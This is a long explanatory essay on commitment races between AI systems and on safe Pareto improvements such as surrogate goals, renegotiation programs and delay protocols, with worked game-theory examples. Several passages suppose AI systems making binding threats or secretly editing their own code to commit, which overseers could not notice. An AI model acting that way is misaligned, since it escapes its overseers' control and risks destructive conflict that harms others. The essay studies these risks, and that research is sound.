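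To avoid this, the developer would have to give the AI the surrogate goal first and then let it choose the demand. DiGiovanni treats it as an open question which bargaining decisions developers need to leave to such successors. The order would matter less if the developer could prove that it would have demanded 80 anyway. But proving this would require verifying what would have happened in other circumstances, which is the hard part of renegotiation programs. DiGiovanni hopes that surrogate goals can avoid this difficulty, because a counterpart might only need to verify that the AI's goals have changed. If so, surrogate goals could be useful before AI systems can read each other's code in full, but their timing would be especially important.

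A scheme in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper similarly requires players to make no other commitments beforehand, but for a different reason. Two players in a game of Chicken agree to avoid the crash, but sell an outsider the right to collect 24 units from them whenever their token choices would have led to one. If each player is expected to choose "dare" one time in six, this right is worth 24 × 1/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the players share the price. But if they could commit to daring half the time before the sale, the right would be worth 6 units.

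### How agents could lose the option

DiGiovanni calls the loss of a future SPI "lock-out" and distinguishes two forms. In implementation lock-out, an early choice leaves later agents unable to carry out an SPI. In incentive lock-out, they could still carry one out, but at least one of them no longer wants to.

A hasty commitment can cause the first problem. If an AI builds a successor that can only demand 60%, the successor can't renegotiate when it meets another demand for 60%. The AI could have avoided this without lowering the demand by adding a clause that lets the successor accept a less harmful outcome if both sides propose it. Such a clause is easy to add before the commitment is made but may be impossible to add afterward. Renegotiation programs have a later deadline than surrogate goals because they can be built around a demand that an agent has already chosen, as long as the demand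 isn't yet irrevocable.

DiGiovanni plans to collect scenarios like this and turn them into a checklist of warning signs for developers and AI systems. He acknowledges that a checklist may not help much if most of the risk comes from commitment races themselves.

Waiting too long can also remove the incentive to use an SPI. Suppose B has already shown A that it will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused, while A has not committed to anything. B expects A to accept 20%, so it sees little benefit in making conflict less destructive. It may even fear that A would refuse if the device were no longer a danger. Before either side had made a demand, both might have welcomed a renegotiation program, since neither could be sure of avoiding conflict.

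The severity of this problem is unknown. DiGiovanni and colleagues' published results assume that agents choose their programs independently, so no agent can influence others by moving first. DiGiovanni reports that the main argument seems to hold without this assumption, but this work is unpublished and he wants to check it more carefully. Conflict could also break out before anyone has put an SPI in place.

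To avoid hasty commitments, developers could keep AI systems from binding themselves until they understand bargaining better. But a system that can't bind itself can't credibly adopt a surrogate goal either, and by the time it can, its rivals may already have made their demands.

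## Whether building commitment ability for safe Pareto improvements speeds the race

Developers could let AI systems bind themselves early, so that surrogate goals and renegotiation programs are ready before anyone makes a demand. But this might speed up the race whose damage safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are meant to limit. Agents could use the same tools to lock in hard demands. Because SPIs need to be adopted early, the tools could come into use before agents can check each other quickly. Agents that expect conflict to do little damage also have less reason to hold back.

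### The same tools can lock in a hard demand

In the CLR example, each system locks a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. It could use the same ability to give the successor a surrogate goal or a renegotiation clause. Similarly, an owner who can bind a subagent to cooperative instructions could also instruct it to refuse anything under 60% and let the counterpart read the instruction.

Some SPIs require agents to bind themselves to fight. A renegotiation program goes ahead with the original conflict if the other side won't propose the same fallback, and countries in a token game may have to fight a real war because of a coin toss. Building such an SPI therefore also creates a way to carry out a costly threat.

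Surrogate goals have a similar problem because they involve changing what an agent values. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) describes "unforgiving" agents that would rather punish a counterpart indefinitely than accept a settlement they dislike. Two such agents that want different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Clifton thinks agents this extreme are quite unlikely. But a developer who can make an AI care about a rival burning money, and prove it, could probably make an AI unforgiving and prove that too.

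A hard demand is also simpler than most SPIs. An agent can make one alone, and the counterpart only has to find out about it. Renegotiation requires two agents to be able to read each other's programs and to propose the same fallback. If commitment tools improve gradually, they will probably be good enough for hard demands before they are good enough for most SPIs.

### Early adoption brings the tools forward

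Agents may have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitment, and DiGiovanni adds that agents that move second might lose the chance to use a safe Pareto improvement. Developers who take this seriously have a reason to build commitment tools sooner, which makes clashes more likely if checking commitments stays slow.

The size of this risk depends on the type of SPI. Renegotiation programs need agents to read each other's code, so work on them should also shorten the verification delay. A surrogate goal may only require proof that an AI's goals have changed, which would help less in detecting a rival's demand.

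CLR is not asking developers to hurry in this way. DiGiovanni accepts that SPIs might come too late to prevent a conflict, but he emphasizes this less because asking companies not to rule out SPIs is less controversial than asking them to prioritize SPIs. He plans to ask AI companies to keep the option open where that takes little effort, without pushing for expensive or far-reaching changes to training. CLR is also developing a benchmark of how well AI systems can do SPI research. Because it is concerned about advancing conceptual reasoning in general, it plans for now to keep the benchmark private rather than offer it to companies as a training target.

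### Cheaper conflict makes hard demands less risky

People often take more risks when somebody else will cover the damage, which economists call moral hazard. DiGiovanni warns of a similar effect in bargaining, where agents may demand more because they expect an SPI to soften any conflict.

The commit-or-wait model gives an idea of how large this effect could be. If a clash costs each agent k units on top of its share of the 100, each commits to a demand of d with probability

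p = (d − 50) / (50 + k).

Suppose d is 90 and k is 50. Each agent then commits 40% of the time, they conflict 16% of the time, and each gets 34 units on average. Now suppose an SPI removes the extra loss, so that k is 0. If the agents keep committing 40% of the time, each saves 50 units in 16% of cases, and the average rises by 8 to 42. But because they now lose less in a conflict, their chance of committing under the formula rises to 40/50, or 80%. They then conflict 64% of the time and get 18 units each on average.

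| Extra loss from conflict (k) | Chance that each commits | Chance of conflict | Average payoff to each | Average payoff if each still committed 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 16% | 34 | 34 |
| 25 | 53% | 28% | 29 | 38 |
| 0 | 80% | 64% | 18 | 42 |

The same pattern holds for other demands above 50. If only one agent commits, it gains exactly what the other loses, so the pair is worse off only when both commit. Compared with an even split, each then loses 50 + k. The average payoff is therefore 50 − p²(50 + k), and substituting the formula for p gives

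50 − (d − 50)² / (50 + k).

A smaller k always lowers this amount. In the example, completely removing the extra loss still benefits the agents if they respond only a little, but the benefit disappears once each commits about 57% of the time.

This matters even when agents are not in equilibrium. An agent should commit if it thinks its counterpart's chance of committing is below p, and the SPI raises this threshold from 40% to 80%. Suppose each agent thinks the other has a 60% chance of committing. Without the SPI, both wait and get 50. With it, both commit and get nothing. If each instead thinks the chance is 30%, both commit either way, and the SPI leaves each of them 50 units better off. An SPI therefore helps agents that would have clashed anyway, but can harm agents that were holding back only because they feared conflict.

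The model assumes that a waiting agent always gives in, so it leaves out an effect that works in the opposite direction. An SPI also reduces how much the agent loses by refusing. If k is 50, an agent that refuses a demand for 90 ends up with −50 instead of 10, a loss of 60 units. If k is 0, it loses only 10 units. To make such demands unprofitable, the agent has to refuse at least 29% of them when k is 50 and 44% when k is 0, but its average loss from refusing at these rates falls from about 17 units per demand to about 4. If agents on both sides know this, hard demands may become less attractive after all.

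### Why the definition still holds

The fall from 34 to 18 is consistent with the definition of an SPI, which compares what agents get from a set of strategies with what they get after the SPI changes those same strategies. In the example, this means comparing 34 with 42, and both agents gain. They end up with 18 only because they chose different strategies to begin with. Moral hazard is therefore a reason to doubt that the prospect of SPIs will leave agents better off, even though every SPI meets the definition.

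DiGiovanni makes this distinction himself. He uses the term "full strategy" for an SPI together with the strategies that agents actually apply it to. He also says SPIs preserve bargaining power only when all else is equal, which sets aside whether agents bargain differently because they expect an SPI to be available.

The agents may even agree to an SPI whose availability has made them worse off. Once the other side has fixed its demand, refusing the SPI only makes a clash more damaging. Both agents therefore accept and get 18 each, although each would have got 34 if nobody had been able to offer an SPI.

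### Keeping demands the same

An agent that foresees this will take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni proposes two possible meanings for this requirement.

- Participation independence: the agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

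Suppose A demands 60% of a pie whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that B wouldn't take part. A satisfies participation independence, because its demand doesn't respond to what B does. It violates foreknowledge independence, because it demanded an extra 10% expecting B to help make conflict less damaging.

The agents in the commit-or-wait model are in A's position. They choose at the same time, so neither can respond to whether the other actually takes part. Participation independence therefore holds automatically, yet the chance of conflict quadruples. Foreknowledge independence would have prevented the increase, because each agent would have kept committing 40% of the time, as it would if it expected no SPI.

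Participation independence may still be enough to get agents to agree. Under this condition, a counterpart that joins is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. When agents choose their programs independently, this condition and DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumptions about beliefs are enough for each agent to prefer an SPI. But as the example shows, all the agents can prefer to join and still be worse off than if SPIs had never been possible.

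According to DiGiovanni, some SPI researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but the precise argument for it is less clear. One advantage is that it protects an agent from its own optimism. Suppose A raises its demand from 50% to 60% because it expects to meet agents that use SPIs, and then meets one that doesn't use them and demands 50%. The two would have reached a deal if A had kept its original demand, but now they end up in a conflict that no SPI makes less harmful.

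The two conditions require different things of developers. To satisfy participation independence, a developer has to build an AI that bargains no harder with agents that join the SPI than with agents that refuse. The developer also has to convince others of this, which may require proving how the AI would have behaved toward another agent.

Foreknowledge independence seems to apply earlier too, to how the company develops its AI. DiGiovanni quotes an example from Oesterheld, who imagines putting an AI in charge of his resources in 20 years. Oesterheld says it would be a problem if knowing he would use surrogate goals led him to make many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train his AI systems. A company would have to decide how stubborn to make its negotiating AI as if every conflict would do its full damage, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had.

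Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by adopting the surrogate goal first and letting the AI that has it decide what to demand. DiGiovanni thinks that if foreknowledge independence is necessary, surrogate goals are more likely to have to come before other commitments. But then developers who want to reduce moral hazard have another reason to build commitment tools early.

Most of this is unsettled. DiGiovanni leaves open how counterparts would judge whether an SPI encourages higher demands, and whether they need foreknowledge independence at all. He also calls his formal definitions provisional.

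DiGiovanni also notes that an agent that refuses SPIs might base its demands on a rough signal, such as whether its counterpart uses SPIs at all, because it fears that others will exploit it if it relies on more detailed information. It might then demand more from every SPI user. In that case, building the ability to commit to SPIs could raise other agents' demands even if the developer's own AI never asks for more.

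### Small gains in credibility can make conflict worse

Moral hazard comes from making conflict less damaging, but more credible commitments could cause harm even if conflict is just as damaging as before. Clifton warned in 2022 that perfect credibility might remove some causes of conflict, while small improvements in credibility might make them worse. If threats become somewhat more credible, agents may make and carry out more of them.

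For example, suppose a successful threat gains the threatener 30 units, and every target who believes the threat gives in. If a target doesn't believe it and refuses, the threatener carries it out, losing 20 units itself and making the target lose 100. The threatener gains on average only if more than 40% of targets believe the threat.

| Targets who believe the threat | Threatener's average gain from a threat | Threats carried out per 100 targets |
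|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | 0 (it makes no threats) |
| 50% | 5 | 50 |
| 90% | 25 | 10 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 |

A developer who raises credibility from 30% to 50% turns a peaceful situation into one where half of all encounters end with a threat being carried out. Raising credibility further reduces the damage, but even at 100% every target has to give in to the threat.

Clifton says that some of CLR's internal game-theoretic modeling supports the warning, but that work is unpublished. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model gives some independent support, since conflict becomes more likely as commitments become more reliable, until peaceful outcomes become possible at 100% reliability. Miettinen and Vanberg found that more reliable commitments can make conflict less likely when several players must all agree, so the warning may not apply to every kind of bargain.

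Weak commitment ability also has drawbacks. Clifton gives the example of two countries that both want a holy site they can't divide. They could draw lots to avoid a war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to do so. Better commitment devices would help these countries. But even when everyone is credible, agents sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to, so the danger of incompatible commitments would remain.

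### Would the ability arrive anyway?

AI systems seem likely to learn to make crude binding commitments whatever SPI researchers do. If so, work on SPIs can affect only how soon this happens. An AI that writes software well can probably edit its own code or build a successor, and companies have commercial reasons to let their agents sign enforceable contracts. Some tools for conditional commitment already exist outside AI. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts that depend on other people's contracts, and suggest that countries could write climate bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

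CLR's current plans also add little to this ability directly, since they consist of tests and research that don't give an AI a new way to bind itself.

The more demanding abilities are less certain to arrive without deliberate effort. Clifton points out that designing a more transparent successor might be slow and difficult, and an AI that spent time on it could fall behind its rivals. Early AIs might also be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can build complete successors or inspect each other's inner workings. They would then be little better than people at solving problems of trust, and developers could prevent some of those conflicts by building cooperative tools in advance.

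A rough calculation suggests that a modest change in timing matters less than moral hazard. Suppose AI systems will face ten dangerous years in which they can commit but can't yet do so safely, with the same small chance of a catastrophic clash each year. Work on SPIs brings the ability to commit forward by a year, so there are eleven dangerous years. If clashes are no more frequent, SPIs have to make the average clash 9% less damaging to make up for the extra year. If moral hazard also makes agents clash four times as often, as in the example with a demand of 90, the required reduction is 77%.

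These figures apply only if the ability was coming anyway. If the SPI work introduced it, that work would be responsible for all the clashes between hard commitments, and only the conflicts that commitments prevent could offset them.

### Commitments that need everyone's consent

Developers might avoid much of the danger if they could make safe Pareto improvements possible without giving AI systems a general ability to bind themselves. The promises that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study look suitable, because others can check them afterwards and nobody has to change an AI's values or inspect its code.

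But this kind of checking doesn't rule out hard demands. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that when a leader commits to a particular strategy, as in a Stackelberg game, others can also check afterwards whether the leader followed it. Even giving up certain actions, which they call "disarmament", is not always peaceful. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel gives up the option to swerve in order to make the other driver swerve.

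Token games are safer because they need everyone's agreement. An enforcer could go further and accept only promises that all the affected parties have signed. Neither system in the CLR example could then use the enforcer to lock in a demand for 60%, because the other wouldn't sign. Everyone affected must sign because two agents could otherwise make a contract that imposes a hard demand on a third. The rule also works only if agents have no other way to bind themselves, such as irreversibly editing their own code.

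Token games also have a practical advantage, because a computer can work out fairly quickly whether an SPI exists when the treaty can use lotteries. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that the same question about disarmament is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly for every large game.

Surrogate goals are harder to limit in this way because an agent adopts them on its own. But DiGiovanni points out that the agent only needs a policy of giving in to surrogate threats as often as it would to equally credible threats against what it really values, not a broad change in its preferences. A developer could try to make that policy binding while leaving the agent's own demands open to revision. Threateners would still need proof that the developer couldn't override the policy.

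Conditional commitments could also include a fallback for when they conflict. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which agents whose commitments are incompatible at one level try to reach agreement by bargaining at the next. This would soften hard demands without removing them, so agents might still demand more because they expect a second chance to bargain.

### Speeding up the cooperative kind

DiGiovanni writes that CLR wants to promote "differential progress on cooperative commitments", which means advancing them faster than the kinds that lead to conflict. The case for this is strongest if crude commitments will arrive anyway. In that case, neglecting SPIs won't keep AI systems from making hard demands, but developers can try to have the cooperative alternative ready in time. Teaching models about SPIs also doesn't necessarily give them new commitment tools. The main difficulty is that the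 two kinds of commitment share many components. For example, a better method for verifying an AI's goals would help both an unforgiving agent and one with a surrogate goal.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), published a year before Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on SPIs, Dafoe and colleagues considered the effects of cooperative ability more broadly. They acknowledged that commitment is useful for threats as well as promises, but hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to benefit society overall. They argued that cooperation directly benefits participants, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. They added that larger cooperative groups have historically seemed more effective than smaller parasitic ones.

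The argument about canceling out doesn't fit commitment races well. Two drivers who both learn to throw out their steering wheels will crash if they both do it. Dafoe and colleagues thought the argument was strongest for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything. For destructive abilities, they relied more on deterrence and cited the restraint nuclear powers have shown toward each other. But deterrence works through the fear of a costly conflict, and an SPI reduces that fear.

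They also asked whether commitment devices that need several parties' consent, such as legal contracts, favor cooperation more than devices an agent can use alone. The token games give a reason to think so. The trained agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also did well with a device that required consent, but the experiment did not compare it with one an agent can use alone.

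### When building the ability helps

| | Building the ability tends to help if | It tends to harm if | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Agents would make hard commitments anyway | Only the fear of conflict holds them back | A simple model |
| Demands | Developers set them as if there would be no SPI | Developers raise them because they expect one | Argument, with open questions |
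| Verification | It improves at least as fast as commitment | It lags behind | Calculations with hypothetical rates |
| Consent | Everyone affected must agree | An agent can bind itself alone | Theory, and experiments with joint plans only |
| Timing | Hard commitments were coming anyway | SPI work introduces them or brings them much closer | Judgment |

A developer might meet one of these conditions but not another. For example, it might keep its AI's demands unchanged but build the tools long before anyone can verify commitments.

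Researchers have argued about moral hazard in SPIs but do not appear to have measured it in AI systems. Oesterheld and colleagues' experiment with language models did not test whether anyone demands more when a surrogate goal is available. In Chen and colleagues' bargaining experiment, the danger of a clash seemed to have little effect on people. If the same is true of AI systems, making clashes less damaging may not encourage many more hard demands. But that experiment varied how well people could avoid a clash, not how much they would lose in one.

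A more direct test would have the same AI agents set their demands twice, once after learning that their counterpart will use an SPI and once after learning that it won't. If they demand more in the first case, they violate foreknowledge independence, and the size of the increase measures the violation. The evaluations that DiGiovanni plans may not test this, because they focus on narrow failures of reasoning about SPIs rather than broad patterns of bargaining.

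## Deferring commitment by choice or by rule

If agents commit before they know enough, an obvious remedy is to make them commit later. One agent can decide to wait, or several can agree to wait. A court, a blockchain or anything else that makes commitments binding can also impose a delay on everyone who uses it.

### When one agent waits

An agent that waits has time to notice what it has overlooked. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, describe agents that are unsure which possibilities are true and have also never thought of some of them, like a board-game player who doesn't know a crucial rule. For example, an AI system might not have imagined that a counterpart could view fairness differently. The earlier it commits, the more likely it is to have missed something like this.

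The agent that waits loses by waiting, and its counterpart gets much of the benefit. In the commit-or-wait model with a demand of 90 and an extra loss of 50 from conflict, each agent gets 34 units on average if neither knows what the other will do. If B knows that A will wait, B commits every time, so B gets 90 and A gets 10. This ends conflict and raises their combined total by 32 units, but A loses 24 and B gains 56. Nothing stops B from taking advantage of A's waiting, because they have no agreement for B to break.

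Waiting can still be worthwhile if A learns enough. Suppose that what A learns is worth m units to it on average, whatever B does. Adding m to A's payoff from waiting changes the earlier threshold: A should wait if it thinks B's chance of committing is above

(d − 50 − m) / (50 + k).

The table gives this threshold for an extra conflict loss (k) of 50.

| Value of what A learns (m) | Demand of 60 | Demand of 90 |
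|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 35% |
| 10 | Always wait | 30% |
| 40 | Always wait | Always wait |

If committing first would bring A only a small advantage, learning a little is enough to justify waiting, but if the advantage is large, A needs to learn a lot or be fairly sure that B will commit anyway. A also loses little by waiting if B can't commit yet, or doesn't know A well enough to predict that it will wait.

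### Advice for overseers

People can also make an AI system wait. Macé and colleagues hope that research on commitment will lead to concrete recommendations to help overseers of advanced AI steer it away from catastrophic commitments. This assumes that the AI stays aligned with its overseers long enough for their advice to matter.

The overseers would need to know which commitments to discourage. One warning sign is an irreversible promise to punish unfair demands, because the counterpart may define fairness differently. The promise is much less dangerous if it includes a milder outcome for cases where both sides think they are being fair. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies could also add good material about safe Pareto improvements to their training data. But he warns that trying to prevent lock-out could have large, harmful side effects, even if avoiding it is good in itself.

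A rule against all irreversible commitments would be easy to state, but it would forbid useful ones. DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI that may not change its values without human approval. That AI can't adopt a surrogate goal once nobody is left to approve it. A blanket ban would also stop an AI from promising to cooperate if its counterpart does, or from binding itself to a peace treaty. Exceptions can solve this problem, but someone then has to check that an AI isn't presenting a hard demand as a permitted commitment.

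A developer that follows such a rule while its rivals don't is in the same position as A. Its AI concedes more to faster counterparts, which may tempt the developer to drop the rule. Overseers also can't stop a commitment they don't notice, such as a small edit the AI makes to its own code.

### When agents agree to wait

An agreement to wait shares the burden more evenly, because every agent gives up the chance to go first. In the same example, both agents get 50 units if they keep the agreement, compared with 34 without it. But either could get 90 by breaking it while the other waits. The average penalty for a breach has to be more than 40 units to remove this temptation. If the agents detect only half of all breaches, the penalty for each detected breach has to be more than 80.

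Someone must also be willing to impose the penalty. Once B has irrevocably committed to 90, A can take the remaining 10 or start a damaging fight, so A may prefer to leave the breach unpunished.

Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the similar problem of how the United States and China could hold each other to a deal on sharing future resources. One possibility is for both to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. This can work if each side can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly relied on satellites and inspections to monitor each other under the treaties that limited their nuclear arsenals.

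An agreement not to commit may meet only the last of these conditions. An AI system could edit its code in secret, and it would need to do so only once. A fixed-term agreement is easier to accept, but Forethought notes that when two powers know a deal will soon expire, they may race for the best bargaining position before it does.

Forethought also suggests stronger methods. Each side could hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish even their own builders for a violation, or the two sides could jointly build an enforcer stronger than either of them. Agents using these methods need a very reliable way to bind themselves to a promise not to bind themselves. They also have to find each other and negotiate first, and some may commit before they have met.

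### A delay that applies to everyone

*Boomerang* proposes a system in which no commitment becomes binding immediately. In the game of Chicken, a steering wheel thrown out of the window would fly back to the driver, who would get one last chance to catch it. The system could be a blockchain network such as Ethereum or a powerful international body. It must establish when each agent published its commitment, and it must be cheaper, easier or more credible to use than the alternatives. The system has three basic rules.

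1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period and becomes binding at the end of it, at its "freeze time". Nobody can shorten the period, since agents would then race to end it.
2. During this period, an agent can decide to withdraw its commitment, but it must keep the decision secret until the freeze time. It submits a hash of the decision, a short code from which nobody can work out the original message. It reveals the message later, and everyone can check that it matches the code. The agent adds random characters to the message so that others can't find it by testing likely guesses. Anyone who learns the decision early gains the power to cancel the commitment, so an agent that tells its opponent "I will not withdraw" will probably lose its commitment.
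3. An agent can make its final decision depend on another agent's final decision only if the other commitment freezes first.

In the proposal's example, Alice and Bob are three minutes from a crash and the tentative period is one minute. If both dare, each loses 100 units. A driver who dares while the other swerves gains 10. A driver who swerves hits a shrubbery and loses 20.

| Time | What happens |
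|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to dare. |
| 0:02 | Bob, who has not yet seen Alice's commitment, publishes the same one. |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a hidden decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't. |
| 0:55 | Alice submits a hidden decision not to withdraw. |
| 1:01 | Alice's commitment reaches its freeze time. |
| 1:02 | Bob's commitment reaches its freeze time. |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision. |
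| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers. The system binds her to daring and cancels Bob's commitment. |

Bob then swerves. Alice gains 10 and he loses 20, whereas in ordinary Chicken both would have lost 100.

Bob's conditional decision is safer than insisting on daring. If Alice keeps her commitment, he loses 20 instead of 100, and if she withdraws, he gains 10 with either decision. He might want to frighten Alice into withdrawing by insisting, but the second rule stops him from showing her his decision in time. Alice can't make her decision conditional, because her commitment freezes first. Both know this, so both can expect Bob to give way.

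The tentative period also gives agents time to discover that their commitments clash, which may not be obvious when there are many parties or their actions have complicated effects. The period has to be longer than the verification delay, and even then it can't help agents that meet long after it ends. A one-minute tentative period would not have prevented the war Kokotajlo describes between two systems that had defined bullying years earlier.

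### Improving on the first outcome

Hitting the shrubbery is still a poor result, and it happened because both drivers committed almost without thinking. At 0:37, Bob sees a better option. They could both stop, and Bob could publicly admit that Alice is the braver driver and pay her one unit. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20.

Alice can't safely agree under the first three rules because she would have to withdraw first, and Bob could then break his promise. *Boomerang* therefore adds a fourth rule, under which an agent may let an earlier commitment depend on its own later one, but the other agent can refuse.

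Bob publishes his offer as a new commitment, which freezes at 1:37, and lets Alice make her decision depend on it. She submits a decision to withdraw if Bob keeps his offer. Keeping it is in his interest, because otherwise Alice is still bound to dare and he has to swerve. At 1:39, he reveals that he is keeping the offer, and both cars stop.

Alice can refuse an offer because her inability to respond to Bob makes her original commitment credible. But being able to refuse also lets her hold out for more. Bob would gain from any payment below 20 units, so Alice could keep refusing until just before her freeze time, and Bob might run out of time to make a new offer. The proposed remedy is a deadline for offers and a short wait before anyone can refuse one, so that both sides know which offer is the last.

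### How agents could get around the delay

The protocol leaves one race, because whoever publishes first still has the advantage. It also works only if agents use it. A commenter objected that an agent expecting to be first would rather make a "real" commitment outside the system. Someone pointed out in reply that Alice loses nothing by staying in the system, since her commitment freezes before Bob's and he can't influence it.

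That reply doesn't cover a rival who uses a faster method. Suppose Bob sees Alice's tentative commitment at 0:02 and immediately and visibly binds himself outside the system. Alice can still withdraw until 1:01, and she would rather lose 20 than 100, so she gives way. The mandatory delay gave Bob a minute to bind himself first. Agents that obey the rule therefore lose out when others don't.

The proposal's author accepts that it may be too easy to commit in other ways, and that making one system dominant would take "a crazy amount of cooperation". Agents might stay with the system because everyone else uses it, or because its members punish those who commit elsewhere. But members who punish also lose something by it, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. Clear-cut methods of commitment, such as smart contracts, are also easier to ban than vague ones, such as staking one's reputation.

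Agents could also cheat inside the system by using a proxy. Bob could announce that he will dare whatever happens, and pay a reliable third party to add the random characters and submit that decision for him. If the third party keeps the characters secret, nobody can prove what it submitted, but Alice may believe Bob because she trusts the third party. The author leaves this problem open.

A reputation for ruthlessness could have the same effect. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will dare with probability u even though he committed second. If she keeps her commitment, she expects 10(1 − u) − 100u, and if she withdraws, she loses 20. She should therefore withdraw if u is above 3/11, or about 27%. Bob might accept a few crashes to persuade future opponents that he is that likely to dare.

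Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from earning a reputation for honesty. The system could instead give new identities only to ruthless agents, but then others would suspect anyone with a new identity.

### Why revocable demands invite larger ones

As DiGiovanni noted about the CLR example, agents may fear that if every agent could withdraw when demands clash, others would respond by demanding more.

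Suppose A makes a revocable demand for 60 units out of 100. B knows that A will withdraw if their demands clash, so B can irrevocably claim 90 and leave A with 10. If A's demand were irrevocable, B's best claim would be 40. If both demands are revocable, the two might withdraw and split the units equally, but either could then gain 40 by making an irrevocable demand for 90 instead. These are the payoffs of the commit-or-wait model, with the revocable demand in place of waiting, so an agent that promises to withdraw whenever demands clash is effectively promising to wait.

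A could discourage B by sometimes refusing to withdraw, about 36% of the time if a clash lowers B's payoff by an extra 50 units. But A would then have to go through with some of the conflicts that the revocable demand was meant to avoid.

*Boomerang* reduces this problem by letting only the later agent respond to the other's decision, so they can't each expect the other to withdraw. But it doesn't limit what the first agent can demand. If Alice and Bob were dividing 100 units, Alice could go first, publish a demand for 99, and expect Bob to accept the last one.

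Being open to exploitation is not always a decisive objection. Macé and colleagues describe a game of Chicken in which Alice's counterpart predicts her choice perfectly. She gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, loses 1 if she swerves and it dares, and loses 10 in a crash. Alice plans to dare whatever she sees, which should make the counterpart swerve. But until she sees it daring, she doesn't consider that it might be "crazy" and dare no matter what she does.

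If Alice is willing to change her plan at that point, a normal counterpart will foresee this and dare on purpose. She then loses 1 whichever kind she meets. If she refuses to change her plan, she loses nothing against a normal counterpart and 10 against a crazy one. She should therefore be willing to change it if, now that she has thought of crazy counterparts, she thinks the chance of meeting one is above 10%. Macé and colleagues prefer this approach even though others can sometimes exploit it.

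### Passing a clash to another round

Clifton's hierarchy of conditional commitments, in which a clash leads to another round of bargaining, avoids some of the problems with revocable demands. B doesn't automatically gain by demanding 90, because A goes to the next round only if B has also committed to doing so.

But a second round can make the first one pointless. Suppose again that the demand is 90 and each agent loses an extra 50 in a conflict, so a single round is worth 34 units to each agent on average. Now add an earlier round with the same choices, in which a clash leads to the second round instead of to conflict. An agent that waits while the other commits gets 10, but it would get 34 on average by clashing and bargaining again. So both agents commit to demanding 90 in the first round, clash every time, and face the same 16% chance of conflict as before.

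The hierarchy only postpones conflict unless the later round is better than the first. It could be better if the agents learn enough between rounds to limit their demands to 60. The second round would then be worth 49 units to each, and the chance of conflict would fall to 1%. The agents could also agree beforehand on a less destructive last resort, as in a renegotiation program.

Fallback rules can also handle demands that are too small. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* suggests a "backup commitment" for dividing anything left over. If the two sides leave 10% of a pie unclaimed, each could take another 4.9%. An agent could then make a modest demand early without losing its share of the remainder.

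### Deals that cannot wait

Some agreements are possible only before the agents know how things will turn out. A homeowner can buy insurance against lightning before a storm, but no insurer will sell it after the house has burned down. Forethought argues that deals about the world after advanced AI could be similar, and that a general policy of waiting would rule them out.

In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of becoming strong enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that both powers value each tenfold increase equally. They would therefore value an even chance of 10,000 or 1 the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is a hundred times more than 1 and a hundred times less than 10,000. Each side would accept any guaranteed share above 100, which leaves 9,800 units of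 possible gains to divide.

These gains shrink as it becomes clearer who will win. If one side's chance of winning is p, it needs at least 10^(4p) units to accept a deal, and the other side needs at least 10^(4(1 − p)).

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Gains left to divide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 |

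Both sides would accept an equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Beyond that point, some deal remains possible until the outcome is certain, but it increasingly favors the stronger side. Forethought shows that, whatever the starting odds, the gains from a deal shrink on average as the sides wait. The stronger side might hope for better terms by waiting, but the weaker side can offer it enough to make an early deal attractive to both.

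The result depends heavily on how the two sides value resources. If each additional unit were worth as much as the one before, a 50% chance of getting 10,000 units would be worth about 5,000, and a guaranteed 5,000 would be no better. An AI system that wanted as many resources as possible might value them this way. It would then have little reason to share, unless a struggle for control would destroy some of what it wanted.

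An early deal must also hold after one side becomes strong enough to break it, so it needs the kind of binding commitment that a strict deferral rule would forbid. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could be enforced but is more hopeful than not.

It mainly warns that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. For example, in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

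Forethought suggests safeguards such as limiting a deal to part of each side's future resources or having it expire after a set time. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent would be. Forethought also suggests that the parties could agree to cancel a deal if a later AI model judged that it had been a mistake given what they knew when they signed it. This gives the parties more room to reconsider than Boomerang's tentative period, but a party that regretted the deal might try to influence the model's judgment.

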